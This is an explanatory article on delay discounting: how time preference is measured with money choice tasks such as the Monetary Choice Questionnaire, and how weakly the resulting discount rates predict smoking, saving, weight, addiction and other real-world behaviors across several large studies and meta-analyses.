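# Whether laboratory-measured discount rates predict real-world behavior

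## What a discount rate is and how it is measured

A discount rate measures how quickly a reward loses value to a person as the wait for it gets longer. Most people prefer $50 today to $50 in a year, and many would accept much less than $50 to avoid the wait. The less they would accept, the higher their discount rate and the more impatient they are. Economists call the subject time preference or intertemporal choice and psychologists call it delay discounting, but both mostly measure it in the same way. They give people a money choice task, a series of choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, and calculate a rate from the answers. In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) sorted 222 empirical papers on discounting by method and found that more than 60% used such tasks.

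Laboratory-measured discount rates are of interest mostly for what they might predict outside the laboratory. Saving for retirement, paying off a credit card, going for a run and not lighting a cigarette all mean giving something up now for a benefit later. If a few minutes of questions about money capture how a person weighs now against later in general, the answers should help predict who does these things. In *Individual Laboratory-Measured Discount Rates Predict Field Behavior*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008) tested this on 555 people in the United States with one such task and 15 behaviors. Many others have since tested it with different tasks and behaviors.

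### Three formulas

Write A for the amount of a reward, D for the delay before it arrives, and V for what it is worth to the person now. Exponential discounting, which Paul Samuelson brought into economics in 1937, takes off the same proportion for every period of waiting:

V = A × δ^D

The discount factor δ is a number a little below 1. With δ = 0.95 per year, $100 a year away is worth $95 now and $100 two years away is worth $90.25. The discount rate is −ln δ, which is roughly 1 − δ, or about 5% a year in this example. The formula implies that people stick to their plans, because the choice between two rewards depends only on their sizes and the time between them. Someone who intends in January to wait from June to July for a larger sum will still want to wait when June comes.

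Psychologists mostly use hyperbolic discounting:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here k is the discount rate per day at the start of the wait. At delay D the rate is k / (1 + kD), so each further day of waiting reduces the reward's value by less than the day before. CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, a page of documentation for a clinical testing program, describes 1/k as the number of days at which a reward has lost half its value.

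Hyperbolic discounting implies that people can change their minds merely because time passes. Suppose someone with k = 0.01 can have $55 today or $75 in 61 days. The $75 is worth about $47 to them now, so they take the $55. If both payments are pushed back by 180 days, the two are worth about $20 and $22, so the same person plans to wait for the $75. When the 180 days are up, they face the original choice and take the $55.

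Behavioral economists usually prefer a third formula, beta-delta (or quasi-hyperbolic) discounting:

V = A if the reward is immediate, and V = β × δ^D × A if it is not

A β below 1 represents present bias, an extra weight on the present in addition to steady discounting. If β is 0.7 and δ is so close to 1 that one day makes little difference, $100 tomorrow is worth about $70 today, but $100 in 31 days is worth almost as much as $100 in 30 days. The formula implies that people make patient plans for the future but become impatient when it is time to carry them out.

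The choice between these formulas matters for prediction. Cheung (2024) points out in *Time Preference* that exponential discounting predicts short-sighted choices in general, but not giving in to temptation or struggling with self-control. It could describe a contented smoker who puts little weight on the year 2050, but not one who resolves every Sunday to quit on Monday but keeps smoking. To tell these two smokers apart, a researcher has to offer some choices in which the sooner payment is immediate and others in which both payments are in the future. Many tasks, including the most popular questionnaire, offer only the first kind.

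### The Monetary Choice Questionnaire

Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, gave 56 heroin addicts and 60 controls of similar age 27 choices between a smaller amount immediately ($11 to $80) and a larger amount ($25 to $85) one week to six months later. Each participant had a 1-in-6 chance of receiving what they had picked on one randomly drawn item. The addicts' discount rates averaged twice those of the controls. The 27 items became known as the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, and researchers still use and revise them. For instance, Wan, Green and Myerson (2025), in *Brief Assessments of Delay Discounting*, examined a version without the nine medium-sized items.

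One item offers $55 today or $75 in 61 days. Suppose someone finds the two exactly equal. Then the $75, discounted for 61 days, must be worth $55 to them:

55 = 75 / (1 + 61k)

Rearranging gives k = (75/55 − 1) / 61 = 0.364 / 61, or about 0.006 per day. At this rate, a reward loses half its value to this person when delayed by about 168 days. This degree of impatience is typical in these studies. Chabris and colleagues found median k values of 0.007, 0.006 and 0.006 in their three samples.

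Nobody reports being exactly indifferent, of course. The respondent just picks one option, and a pick places their k on one side of a line. Taking the $55 means k is above 0.006, and waiting for the $75 means it is below. The other 26 items draw lines elsewhere, but they do not draw 26 new ones. PhenX Toolkit's *Delayed Reward Discounting (Monetary-Choice Questionnaire)*, an entry in a catalogue of standard measures for health research, lists the k at which each item is a toss-up, and there are only nine different values, with three items at each:

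| k at indifference | Small reward | Medium reward | Large reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 | $34 or $35 in 186 days | $54 or $55 in 117 days | $78 or $80 in 162 days |
| 0.0004 | $28 or $30 in 179 days | $47 or $50 in 160 days | $80 or $85 in 157 days |
| 0.001 | $22 or $25 in 136 days | $54 or $60 in 111 days | $67 or $75 in 119 days |
| 0.0025 | $25 or $30 in 80 days | $49 or $60 in 89 days | $69 or $85 in 91 days |
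| 0.006 | $19 or $25 in 53 days | $40 or $55 in 62 days | $55 or $75 in 61 days |
| 0.016 | $24 or $35 in 29 days | $34 or $50 in 30 days | $54 or $80 in 30 days |
| 0.041 | $14 or $25 in 19 days | $27 or $50 in 21 days | $41 or $75 in 20 days |
| 0.10 | $15 or $35 in 13 days | $25 or $60 in 14 days | $33 or $80 in 14 days |
| 0.25 | $11 or $30 in 7 days | $20 or $55 in 7 days | $31 or $85 in 7 days |

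Waiting earns little at the top of the table and a lot at the bottom, so a consistent respondent takes the immediate money down to some row and waits in every row after it. The questionnaire mixes up the order of the items so that this pattern is not obvious to the person answering. If the switch comes between the rows with k values of 0.0025 and 0.006, the respondent has made 12 immediate choices and 15 delayed ones. The usual score is the geometric mean of the k values on either side of the switch (the square root of their product), here about 0.0039. A geometric mean suits the design because each row's k is about two and a half times the one above.

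A consistent person can switch at one of eight places between the nine rows, always wait, or never wait, so only ten scores are possible. By convention, always waiting scores 0.00016 and never waiting scores 0.25. Someone with a true k of 0.0061 and someone with a true k of 0.0155 both score 0.0098, although a reward loses half its value in 164 days for the first person and 65 days for the second. The scale is even less precise at its ends. The PhenX Toolkit warns that the questionnaire fails to separate very impulsive people from one another and may need extra items for them.

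Real answers are often slightly inconsistent, so the scorer picks the k that agrees with the most choices, or the geometric mean if several tie. Kaplan's *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire* recommends also reporting the share of choices that fit the chosen k, because a low share suggests the respondent was guessing or not paying attention. Scoring the three reward sizes separately and averaging the results gives a somewhat finer scale. Chabris and colleagues got a continuous scale by treating each choice as partly random. In their model, a person is more likely to wait the more the discounted value of the later reward exceeds the immediate reward, and each person's k is the value that makes their 27 answers most likely. This method doesn't work for people who always or never wait, so Chabris and colleagues excluded them.

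A much cruder alternative is the share of times a person chose to wait. In *Addictive use of digital devices in young children*, which used a German translation, this share correlated at −0.98 with the logarithm of k. Fitting a hyperbola therefore adds very little if the aim is to rank people.

### Price lists, budgets and self-ratings

Economists more often use a price list, in which the dates and one amount stay fixed while the other amount rises, such as $10 today or $11 tomorrow, $10 today or $12 tomorrow, then $10 today or $13 tomorrow. The row at which a person starts to wait brackets their rate, much as in the questionnaire, but the ordered layout makes inconsistent answers rarer. Two variants are faster. In a matching task, people name the amount that would make them indifferent between the two options. In a staircase, each answer determines the next offer, so a handful of questions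 can narrow down the rate. With both, it is hard to pay participants based on their answers and still give them a reason to answer honestly. In a staircase, for example, a participant could feign impatience early to get better offers later.

All of these tasks have trouble separating impatience from a second reason for turning down a larger, later reward. In Cheung's example, a person may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow partly because waiting is unpleasant and partly because the second apple is less of a treat than the first. Economists call this decline in added value the curvature of utility. A researcher who ignores it and assumes that two apples are worth twice as much as one will overestimate the person's impatience. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced the convex time budget in 2012 to measure curvature and discounting together. Participants divide a budget between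 an earlier and a later date, at an interest rate that varies from question to question. Someone who values every dollar equally should put the whole budget on one date, so the extent to which people split the money provides information about curvature.

The shortest measure is a self-rating. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, asks "Are you generally an impatient person, or someone who always shows great patience?" Answers correlate with choices on an incentivized price list, though according to Cheung the correlation is only 0.15. Answers to another item in the survey, about living for today without thinking of tomorrow, correlate with paid choices when the sooner payment is immediate but not when both payments are in the future, which suggests that the item measures present bias in particular.

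Economists traditionally distrust choices between hypothetical rewards, but large surveys can seldom afford to pay real ones. Cheung cites two meta-analyses, one on impatience and one on present bias, and neither found that hypothetical rewards changed the estimates, so using them seems to be a smaller problem than that distrust suggests.

### Correlation and variance explained

Most of the evidence on prediction comes as a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures move together. Squaring r gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences between people in one measure that goes along with differences in the other. This share is 1% for an r of 0.10 and 9% for an r of 0.30.

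Suppose patience and saving both follow a bell curve, and take 100 people from the more patient half of the population. If patience and saving were unrelated, about 50 of them would also be in the half that saves more. With r = 0.10 it would be about 53, and with r = 0.30 about 60. A correlation of that size is of little use for judging an individual, but it can still matter to a pension fund with a million members. Cohen and colleagues conclude from their review that measures of time preference explain less than 5% of the variation in real behavior in almost all cases, which corresponds to an r below about 0.22.

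Raw values of k are heavily skewed. In one sample of Chabris and colleagues, the median was 0.007 and the highest value was 0.241, more than thirty times as large. A few very impatient people could therefore create or hide a correlation, so researchers usually work with the logarithm of k or with percentile ranks. Chabris and colleagues cut off the top 5% and checked that ranks gave the same pattern of results.

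### Level, ranking and cause

It is easy to take evidence on one question about discount rates for evidence on another. One question is whether the average rate is realistic. The person in the worked example is as patient as the typical participant, and yet by the hyperbolic formula a reward a year away has lost more than two thirds of its value to them. Anyone who applied that attitude to their whole life would hardly keep a savings account. Estimates also swing with the method. Cohen and colleagues report three studies of Danish adults that put the average discount rate at 28%, 10% and 9% a year. The 28% assumes that every dollar counts the same, while the 10% comes from a study that corrected for curvature, which it estimated from choices between gambles. In the simplest version of that correction the discount rate is

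ρ = (1 − γ) × ln(later amount / sooner amount) / years between them

where γ measures curvature, so a γ of 0.5 cuts the estimated rate in half. But Cheung notes that researchers who measure curvature from choices over time, instead of borrowing it from gambles, find hardly any, and then there is little to correct. Nobody has settled what the true average is.

To predict behavior, a task must rank people correctly by patience, but it need not get their average discount rate right. If a task doubled everyone's k, log k would shift by the same amount for everyone, and its correlations with other measures would not change. Prediction suffers when errors differ between people. Someone who needs cash for the rent will take the $55 today however patient they are, and someone who answers carelessly may get a different score next month. A weak correlation with smoking could therefore mean that the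 task ranks people badly, or that it ranks them well but smoking depends mostly on other things.

Even a correct ranking does not show whether patience causes the behavior. The heroin addicts may have started on the drug because they were impatient, the drug may have made them impatient, or the habit may have left them so short of money that immediate cash was worth more. The 1999 comparison is consistent with all three explanations. Dieting is also hard to interpret. Chabris and colleagues counted it as a sign of patience, since dieters give up pleasure now for health later, but noted that people tend to diet because they are overweight, and impatience may be part of why they gained the weight.

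## Surveys that test many behaviors at once

Most research on discounting and behavior, like the 1999 comparison of heroin addicts with controls, takes one behavior or one group of patients and checks whether discount rates differ. Together, such studies can mislead readers even if each one is honest. Suppose a researcher asks people about 15 behaviors that have nothing to do with patience and tests each link at the usual 5% level. If the behaviors are also unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one link is statistically significant is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. With 36 behaviors, it is 84%. If the researcher writes up only the significant link, readers will mistake a chance result for a real relationship.

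Selection also exaggerates links that are real. In a sample of 100 people, a correlation must reach about 0.20 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size can find a significant link only by overestimating it twofold. Researchers who report every behavior they measured avoid both problems, because the behaviors that discount rates failed to predict still count toward the average. They still decide what to ask, how to score it and whom to leave out. The researchers who have run such surveys also chose behaviors they expected to be related to patience, so their averages describe behaviors of that kind rather than human behavior in general.

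### Fifteen behaviors in three samples

Chabris and colleagues promised to report every behavior they had expected to reflect impatience, "warts and all". Their 555 participants came from three studies. For the Weight study, they recruited 126 people through advertisements around Boston seeking normal-weight, overweight and obese participants, whom they weighed and measured. The Cognition study had 103 participants, mostly students, who spent about three and a half hours on mental tests and other tasks. The Web study had 326 participants, nearly all with college degrees, recruited through sites such as Craigslist and e-mails to groups such as science graduate students.

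Everyone answered the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, with the same 1-in-6 chance of payment as in 1999. In the Weight study, for example, participants rolled a die at the end of the session, and anyone who rolled a six drew a numbered card to determine which of the 27 choices would be paid. The behaviors ranged from smoking and flossing to gambling and late credit card payments. Chabris and colleagues scored each behavior so that a higher number was expected to go with a higher discount rate.

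The discount rate predicted behavior best in the Weight study. It explained 7.9% of the variation in body mass index (weight adjusted for height), 5.9% in smoking, 5.2% in exercise and 2.1% in dieting. The correlation with body mass index was 0.28, the highest for any single behavior in the three studies. When Chabris and colleagues combined the four behaviors into one index, which averages out some of the causes peculiar to each, the discount rate explained 14.6% of the variation, a correlation of 0.38. Depression symptoms explained 8.8%, the second-highest share.

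The Web study by Chabris and colleagues covered 14 behaviors. After controlling for age, sex, education and cognitive ability, they found that the results for four of the eight health behaviors ran opposite to the expected direction, about what chance would produce. More impatient people exercised more, saw the dentist more often, flossed more and followed their prescriptions more faithfully, and the prescription result was statistically significant. Of the 14 behaviors, only body mass index and paying the credit card bill in full had a significant link in the expected direction. An index of all 14 had a correlation of 0.09 with the discount rate.

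The table gives the share of variance that each predictor explained by itself, averaged over the behaviors in each study:

| Predictor | Weight (4 behaviors) | Cognition (2 behaviors) | Web (14 behaviors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 5.3% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Cognitive ability | not used | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Depression symptoms | 4.4% | not used | not used |
| Age (including age squared) | 2.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
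| Sex | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Education | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Chabris and colleagues concluded that "the discounting glass is half full". They accept that the correlations are small, but they argue that the discount rate should be compared with other predictors rather than judged by how much variance it explains, because hundreds of things affect whether someone smokes and no single trait can explain much of it. In the Cognition study, 27 questions about money were slightly better predictors than a cognitive ability score based on 682 questions.

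This argument works for the Weight and Cognition studies. It fails for the Web study, which supplied more than half of the 555 people, because cognitive ability, age and sex all predicted behavior better than the discount rate there. Chabris and colleagues suspect that the Web data are noisy because people answered at home, and all their predictors together did explain much less there than in the other two studies. But the same noise would have affected the other predictors too. Chabris and colleagues reply that a survey records age and sex almost perfectly, and that their cognitive tests were much longer than the money choice task. Chance probably contributed as well. With only 126 people, the 14.6% in the Weight study is consistent with a true value anywhere between about 5% and 27%.

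They also caution that the questionnaire probably measures discount rates with a lot of error, and that they may have scored some behaviors the wrong way round. They counted exercise as a sacrifice for later health, for example, but some people run because it feels good right away. Their participants were unusually educated, and many lived around Boston. They call the results "only suggestive", though they believe these flaws mostly obscured the links and did not create them.

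### Thirty-six behaviors

Bartels, Li and Bharti ran a larger version of the same test in *How Well Do Laboratory-Derived Estimates of Time Preference Predict Real-World Behaviors?* (2023). They recruited 1,576 Americans, about half from Amazon Mechanical Turk (a website where people do small paid tasks) and half from a market research panel. The first survey was in December 2013 and the second was four and a half months later, and 1,308 people completed both.

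The money choice task had 12 items, such as $816 now or $860 in three months, and $816 now or $5,440 in a year. All the choices were hypothetical. A person's score was the number of times they chose to wait, which averaged about five. The 36 behaviors included most of those in the 2008 study, plus others such as getting tattoos, leaving dirty dishes overnight and driving recklessly. A separate group of participants judged which end of each scale was more far-sighted, so a positive correlation means patient people behave more prudently.

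Twenty of the 36 correlations were statistically significant, far more than the two or so expected by chance if patience were unrelated to all the behaviors. But the sample was so large that even a correlation of 0.06 was significant. Ignoring signs, the median correlation was 0.07, and three quarters were 0.12 or lower. Correcting for the unreliability of the measures raises the median only to 0.10. After Bartels and colleagues controlled for 15 other variables, including age, personality and financial literacy, patience still had a significant positive link with 18 of the behaviors.

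The table shows 14 of the behaviors, with the correlations that experts on time preference had predicted:

| Behavior | Observed correlation with patience | Average expert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pays credit card balance in full | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Accumulates wealth | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gets dental cleanings | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Attains a high level of education | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Saves a high percentage of income | 0.15 | 0.23 |
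| Has no tattoos | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Does not use tobacco | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Flosses | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Does not gain excess weight | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Does not gamble | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Does not overeat | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Does not drink alcohol | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Actively exercises | −0.01 | 0.14 |
| Does not drive recklessly | −0.03 | 0.08 |

Paying the credit card in full has a far stronger link with the discount rate than almost any other behavior. It also had the strongest link in the 2008 Web study, which makes a fluke less likely. The exact size of the correlation is uncertain, though, because it fell to 0.13 when Bartels and colleagues repeated the analysis with ranks, while the correlation for accumulating wealth hardly changed.

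Patience correlated more strongly with an index of ten financial behaviors (0.27) than with indexes of health (0.16) and general prudence (0.15). This may just mean that choices about money predict other choices about money better than they predict other behaviors. But the link varied a lot among the financial behaviors, and neither using coupons nor taking out a mortgage was significantly related to patience. The credit card item accounted for almost all of the difference between the groups.

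Bartels and colleagues tried to explain this variation by asking people to rate each behavior on 23 characteristics, such as whether it involves weighing costs against benefits, is a habit, or feels good right away. They expected patience to matter most where people deliberately trade the present against the future, as in saving, and least where people have to resist an urge, as with cake at an office party. A few characteristics had significant effects, but further analysis produced no pattern that made theoretical sense. Bartels and colleagues write that "we do not know why" patience is relevant to some behaviors and hardly relevant to others that look just as suitable.

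### How patience compares with other predictors

The 2008 study compared the discount rate mainly with demographics and cognitive ability. Bartels and colleagues compared it with stronger predictors, including five personality traits and the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, a questionnaire about how impulsively a person thinks and acts. They tested whether each of the 16 predictors helped explain the 36 behaviors with the others in the same regression.

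Patience ranked fifth by number of significant links to the behaviors, behind extraversion, age, impulsiveness and parents' education. It ranked seventh by the typical strength of the links, with a median standardized coefficient of 0.059, compared with 0.104 for impulsiveness. Height, which the survey needed only to calculate body mass index, predicted seven of the 36 behaviors better than patience did. Bartels and colleagues conclude that someone who only wanted to predict these behaviors would do better to measure impulsiveness, extraversion or age.

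This ranking counts links in either direction, so extraversion scores well whether extraverts are more prudent or less. The impulsiveness scale also has an advantage over the money choice task because it asks people to describe their own conduct, as did the questions about the 36 behaviors. Some of the overlap may therefore come from how people like to describe themselves. Still, patience did not rank near the top, even though Bartels and colleagues had chosen the behaviors because they have delayed consequences.

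### What the experts expected

Whether a correlation of 0.07 is disappointing depends on what one expected. To find out what specialists expected, Bartels and colleagues asked 55 researchers to forecast all 36 correlations. More than half had studied the subject for over ten years. Each received $100, and the most accurate forecaster won a $500 donation to a charity of their choice.

The experts' forecasts averaged 0.11 and the observed correlations averaged 0.08, which rises to about the experts' average after correction for measurement error. The experts were mostly wrong about which behaviors discount rates fail to predict. They significantly overestimated 16 correlations, including the ten weakest, and underestimated six. For example, they forecast 0.14 for exercise. They seem to have assumed that patience would matter a little for every behavior, but it matters somewhat for a few and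 not at all for many.

As a group, the 55 experts still had a good idea of the order. Their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.60 with the results. The correlation for a typical expert was only 0.28, and just one expert did better than the averaged forecasts. Accuracy had no detectable relation to years in the field or confidence. This matters for reading the older literature because researchers use these intuitions to decide which single behavior to study next.

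### Paid choices in a representative sample

Bartels and colleagues did not pay participants for their choices, and Chabris and colleagues' participants were far from typical Americans. Bradford, Courtemanche and colleagues (2014) dealt with both problems in *Time Preferences and Consumer Behavior*. They surveyed 1,325 adults, using quotas to match the United States population by age, education and gender. Participants used price lists to choose between $30 later and $8 to $29 sooner. Between 5% and 20% of them, depending on the phase of the survey, received a gift card based on one of their answers.

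After controlling for demographics and attitudes to risk, Bradford and colleagues found that more patient people smoked, snacked, and binge drank less, had lower credit card balances, and were more likely to have health insurance and retirement savings. Some of these differences were big enough to notice. People one standard deviation more patient than average smoked about one cigarette a day less (counting nonsmokers as zero) and were four percentage points more likely to have health insurance. The link with exercise was again not statistically significant, though this time the estimate was in the expected direction.

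They also estimated present bias separately, and it had its own links with smoking, binge drinking and poor mental health. For some measures of general health, its effect was about twice as large as that of steady discounting. To test whether health questions predict health better than money questions do, they asked people to choose between a migraine drug available now and a longer-lasting one available later. The migraine choices generally predicted health less well than the money choices did. So although discount rates predicted financial behaviors best in the 2023 survey, matching the topic of the questions to the behavior doesn't necessarily improve predictions.

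In 2009, Stian Reimers and colleagues measured discounting with only a single choice, which they related to age, income, education and a range of impulsive behaviors. Later researchers often cite this study and the one by Chabris and colleagues as proof that money choices work. *How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other*, a study of risk factors for heart disease, cites both as evidence that price lists have "predictive validity". That description is fair in the sense that the correlations are reliably above zero, but a doctor could not use the task to identify which patients smoke.

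### Predicting individuals

Arfer and Luhmann (2017), in *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, tested prediction in the more demanding sense, which is predicting the behavior of people whose data were not used to fit the model. A correlation measures how well a line fits people whose behavior the researcher already knows, and some of that fit is always due to chance, because the line also fits random quirks of the sample. In tenfold cross-validation, researchers divide the sample into ten parts, fit the model on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until they have predicted every part. They then compare the result with the simplest possible rule, which for a yes-or-no behavior is to guess the more common answer for everyone.

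Their first study used 181 people from Mechanical Turk and three kinds of money choice task, one of which consisted of the medium-sized items from the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. The behaviors were similar to those in the 2008 study, and so was the share of variance explained. But no task predicted any yes-or-no behavior better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. For example, about 76% of the participants did not use tobacco, so guessing "no" for everyone was right 76% of the time. With the money choices added, the guesses were right 75% or 76% of the time, depending on the task. The only improvement was a tiny one for hours of exercise. More flexible statistical methods hardly helped, and neither did a second version of each task with both payments in the future, which should have picked up present bias.

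To rule out a problem with their small sample or their questions, Arfer and Luhmann used data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, a government study that has interviewed the same Americans for decades. In 2006, when the participants were in their forties, interviewers asked them to imagine winning $1,000 and to name the smallest extra sum for which they would wait a month, and then a year. This gave 7,127 usable pairs of answers. Arfer and Luhmann built 40 outcomes from 1,034 other questions in the survey and decided how to code them without looking at the answers about waiting.

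The patience answers were significantly linked to outcomes in 52 of 80 tests, two for each outcome, but they usually improved predictions little or not at all. The largest improvement was for retirement accounts, where always predicting the more common answer was right for 52% of people and using the patience answers raised this to 57%. For reading nutrition labels, accuracy rose from 51% to 54%. For the other yes-or-no outcomes, it rose by about one percentage point or less, and for half of the 32 it fell. The patience answers did not improve predictions of smoking. Predictions of family income were off by about $44,000 without the patience answers, and adding them reduced the error by less than $900.

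The model that fitted the retirement data best was worse than the simpler model at predicting outcomes for new people. It treated almost every distinct pair of answers as its own category and predicted the most common outcome in that category. It was right for 61% of the people whose data were used to fit it, but for only 56% of new people.

Arfer and Luhmann conclude that these tests are not useful for predicting such behavior, at least by themselves. The results support this conclusion when the task is to guess yes or no about one person. But for uncommon behaviors, accuracy can miss real differences in risk. About 27% of the cohort smoked, and the patience answers explained 0.9% of the variation, a correlation of roughly 0.1. With that correlation, someone more impatient than five out of six people has about a 31% chance of smoking instead of 27%. The best guess for that person is still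 "no", so the higher risk doesn't change the number of correct guesses.

Patience explained 3.4% of the variation both in having a retirement account and in having any money in a bank account or savings bonds. It raised the accuracy of predictions by five percentage points for retirement accounts, where people split almost evenly, but not at all for savings, where 72% gave the same answer.

### What self-reports cannot show

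All of these surveys rely almost entirely on people's own reports of their behavior. The one clear exception is the Weight study, where researchers used a tape measure and a scale. People forget how often they exercise and round off how much they save, and such errors weaken correlations. The wish to appear sensible can also create false correlations. Someone may say they would wait for the $75 and also that they floss every day, which would look like a link between patience and flossing. Arfer and Luhmann point out that they at least asked about objective things, like minutes of sleep, which leave less room for interpretation than feelings do.

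Missing answers can also bias the results. Bradford and colleagues found that impatient people were more likely to refuse to give their height or weight. If those who refuse tend to be heavier, surveys that drop them will underestimate the link between impatience and weight. The correlation between discount rate and body mass index was 0.28 in the Weight study, where Chabris and colleagues weighed people themselves, and 0.24 and 0.18 in the two studies where people reported their own weight. The higher correlation is consistent with this bias, but the Weight study also deliberately recruited obese people, and a wider range of weights would raise the correlation anyway.

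These surveys also don't predict behavior in the ordinary sense, because their questions were mostly about the past, such as credit card payments over the previous two years. Some of the cohort's outcomes, including criminal convictions, come from interviews in 1980, 26 years before the cohort answered the question about the $1,000. A link between patience at 45 and a conviction before 25 does not show that measuring patience early would have helped predict the conviction.

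Some of the questions also measure their subject only loosely. Chabris and colleagues measured wealth by asking people to compare themselves with their friends and with siblings and cousins of a similar age. The discount rate explained almost none of the variation in the answers. A careful saver with rich friends counts as impatient on that question, and correcting the error would require account balances.

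## Smoking, drinking, weight and exercise

In the two largest surveys, patience accounted for only about 1% of the variation in smoking. The link looks much stronger in clinical research. The heroin addicts in the 1999 study had discount rates twice those of their controls, and researchers have since reported steep discounting in smokers, alcoholics, cocaine users, gamblers and obese people. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how clinical researchers choose their participants and which statistic they report.

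### Two designs and two scales

In a case-control study, researchers recruit people with and without a condition and compare the two groups' average discount rates. They report Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). In a continuous study, they measure how much each participant smokes, drinks or weighs, and report the correlation with discount rate.

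A d usually looks bigger than the r that describes the same data. To convert one into the other, suppose the two groups are equally large and the variance of discounting within each group is 1. The averages lie d apart, so each is d/2 away from the overall average, and the variance between the groups is d²/4. The total variance is then 1 + d²/4. The share that goes along with group membership is r² = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4), which simplifies to

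r = d / √(d² + 4)

In *Steep discounting of delayed monetary and food rewards in obesity*, Amlung, Petker and colleagues (2016) pooled the research on weight and found a d of 0.43, which they describe as a medium effect. This converts to an r of about 0.21, or 4.4% of the variance.

Even the converted figure can overstate the link in the general population, because case-control studies often leave out the people in the middle. A study that compares dependent smokers with people who have never smoked, for example, leaves out occasional smokers and people who have quit. Suppose discounting and drinking both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.14 in the whole population. If a researcher compares only the tenth who drink most with the tenth who drink least, the d will be about 0.50, which converts to an r of 0.24. That is 70% higher than the population correlation because the study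 excluded the middle four fifths of drinkers.

The 4 in the formula is also correct only for groups of equal size. Researchers tend to recruit about as many patients as controls, but people with the condition are usually a small minority in the general population. If a share p of the population has the condition, 1 / (p(1 − p)) replaces the 4. For a condition that affects one person in ten, a d of 0.43 corresponds to an r of only 0.13.

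### Addiction

The most influential summary of the case-control research is *Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior* (MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues, 2011). It covers 46 studies and 56,013 people, with 64 comparisons between a group with some addictive behavior and a control group. The addicted or heavy-using group discounted money significantly more steeply in 48 of the comparisons, and the control group did so in none.

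The size of the difference depends on whether seven of the comparisons are included. These seven used only one to three questions about money, mostly in very large samples, and supplied more than 90% of the participants. The pooled d was 0.15 with them included. When MacKillop and colleagues removed them, the other 57 comparisons gave a d of 0.58. If one person were picked at random from each group, a d of 0.58 means the addicted person would have the higher discount rate about 66% of the time, compared with 54% for a d of 0.15 and 50% if the groups did not differ.

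MacKillop and colleagues defend the higher figure because one to three questions measure discounting crudely and invite careless answers. This surely explains part of the gap, but it can hardly explain all of it. For noise alone to shrink a d of 0.58 to the 0.13 found with the brief measures, about 95% of the variation in people's answers to them would have to be noise. The surveys also compared different groups of people. One compared daily drinkers with everyone who drank less often, including those who never drank, whereas many of the laboratory studies compared diagnosed alcoholics with healthy controls. So the 0.58 applies to patients, and the 0.13 may be closer to the true figure for the public.

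The pooled effect was also larger for more severe problems, with a d of 0.61 for groups with clinical levels of addiction and 0.45 for groups who merely smoked, drank or gambled a lot. The gap was wider among drinkers (0.50 against 0.26), but among smokers d was 0.57 for both groups.

Selective publication may also have inflated these figures, because many of the studies were small (one compared nine alcoholics with nine controls). Researchers check for this with a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, and a gap on the side of weak results suggests that some are missing. Two of the four checks that MacKillop and colleagues ran on the 57 comparisons pointed to such a gap. When they filled in the presumed missing studies, the d fell from 0.58 to 0.43. The table shows the same adjustment for the clinical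 groups, with the adjusted d converted to r:

| Clinical group | Comparisons | d | Adjusted d | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Tobacco | 11 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Opiates | 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Stimulants | 6 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Gambling | 6 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

Discounting seems to be most strongly associated with addiction to cocaine, methamphetamine and gambling, but the differences between addictions were not statistically significant, and some rows are based on very few comparisons.

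MacKillop and Amlung later pooled the continuous studies with other colleagues in *Steep delay discounting and addictive behavior* (Amlung, Vedelago and colleagues, 2017). They found an r of 0.14, or 2% of the variance. Discounting correlated more strongly with the severity of an addiction than with how much or how often people used. The correlation did not differ detectably between types of addiction or between ways of measuring discounting. This r and the earlier review's d of 0.50 for alcoholics match the two numbers in the example of the heaviest and lightest drinkers, so the two reviews may well describe the same modest link.

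Gambling offers the clearest comparison of the two designs, because Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues (2021) pooled results from both in one review of 78 studies, *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions*. The 28 case-control comparisons gave a d of 0.82, which converts to an r of 0.38, while the 25 correlations averaged 0.22. Part of that gap arises because eight of the 25 correlations came from samples made up entirely of people with gambling problems. These samples include no one at the low end of the scale, which makes their correlations smaller than they would be in the general population. In both designs, about three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error.

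The evidence on other proposed behavioral addictions is weaker. Weinsztok and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 for heavy internet and smartphone use and 0.12 for food addiction. Their case-control comparisons showed a d of 0.89 for internet gaming disorder, but much of that effect came from a single study. The six comparisons for internet and smartphone use showed a nonsignificant d of 0.16.

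Cannabis use seems to be less closely tied to discounting than other drug use is. The one cannabis study in the 2011 review had a nonsignificant d of 0.20, and a later meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.08 with cannabis use. Impatience may matter less for cannabis, but that would be hard to explain if steep discounting is a process common to all addictions, as some researchers have proposed.

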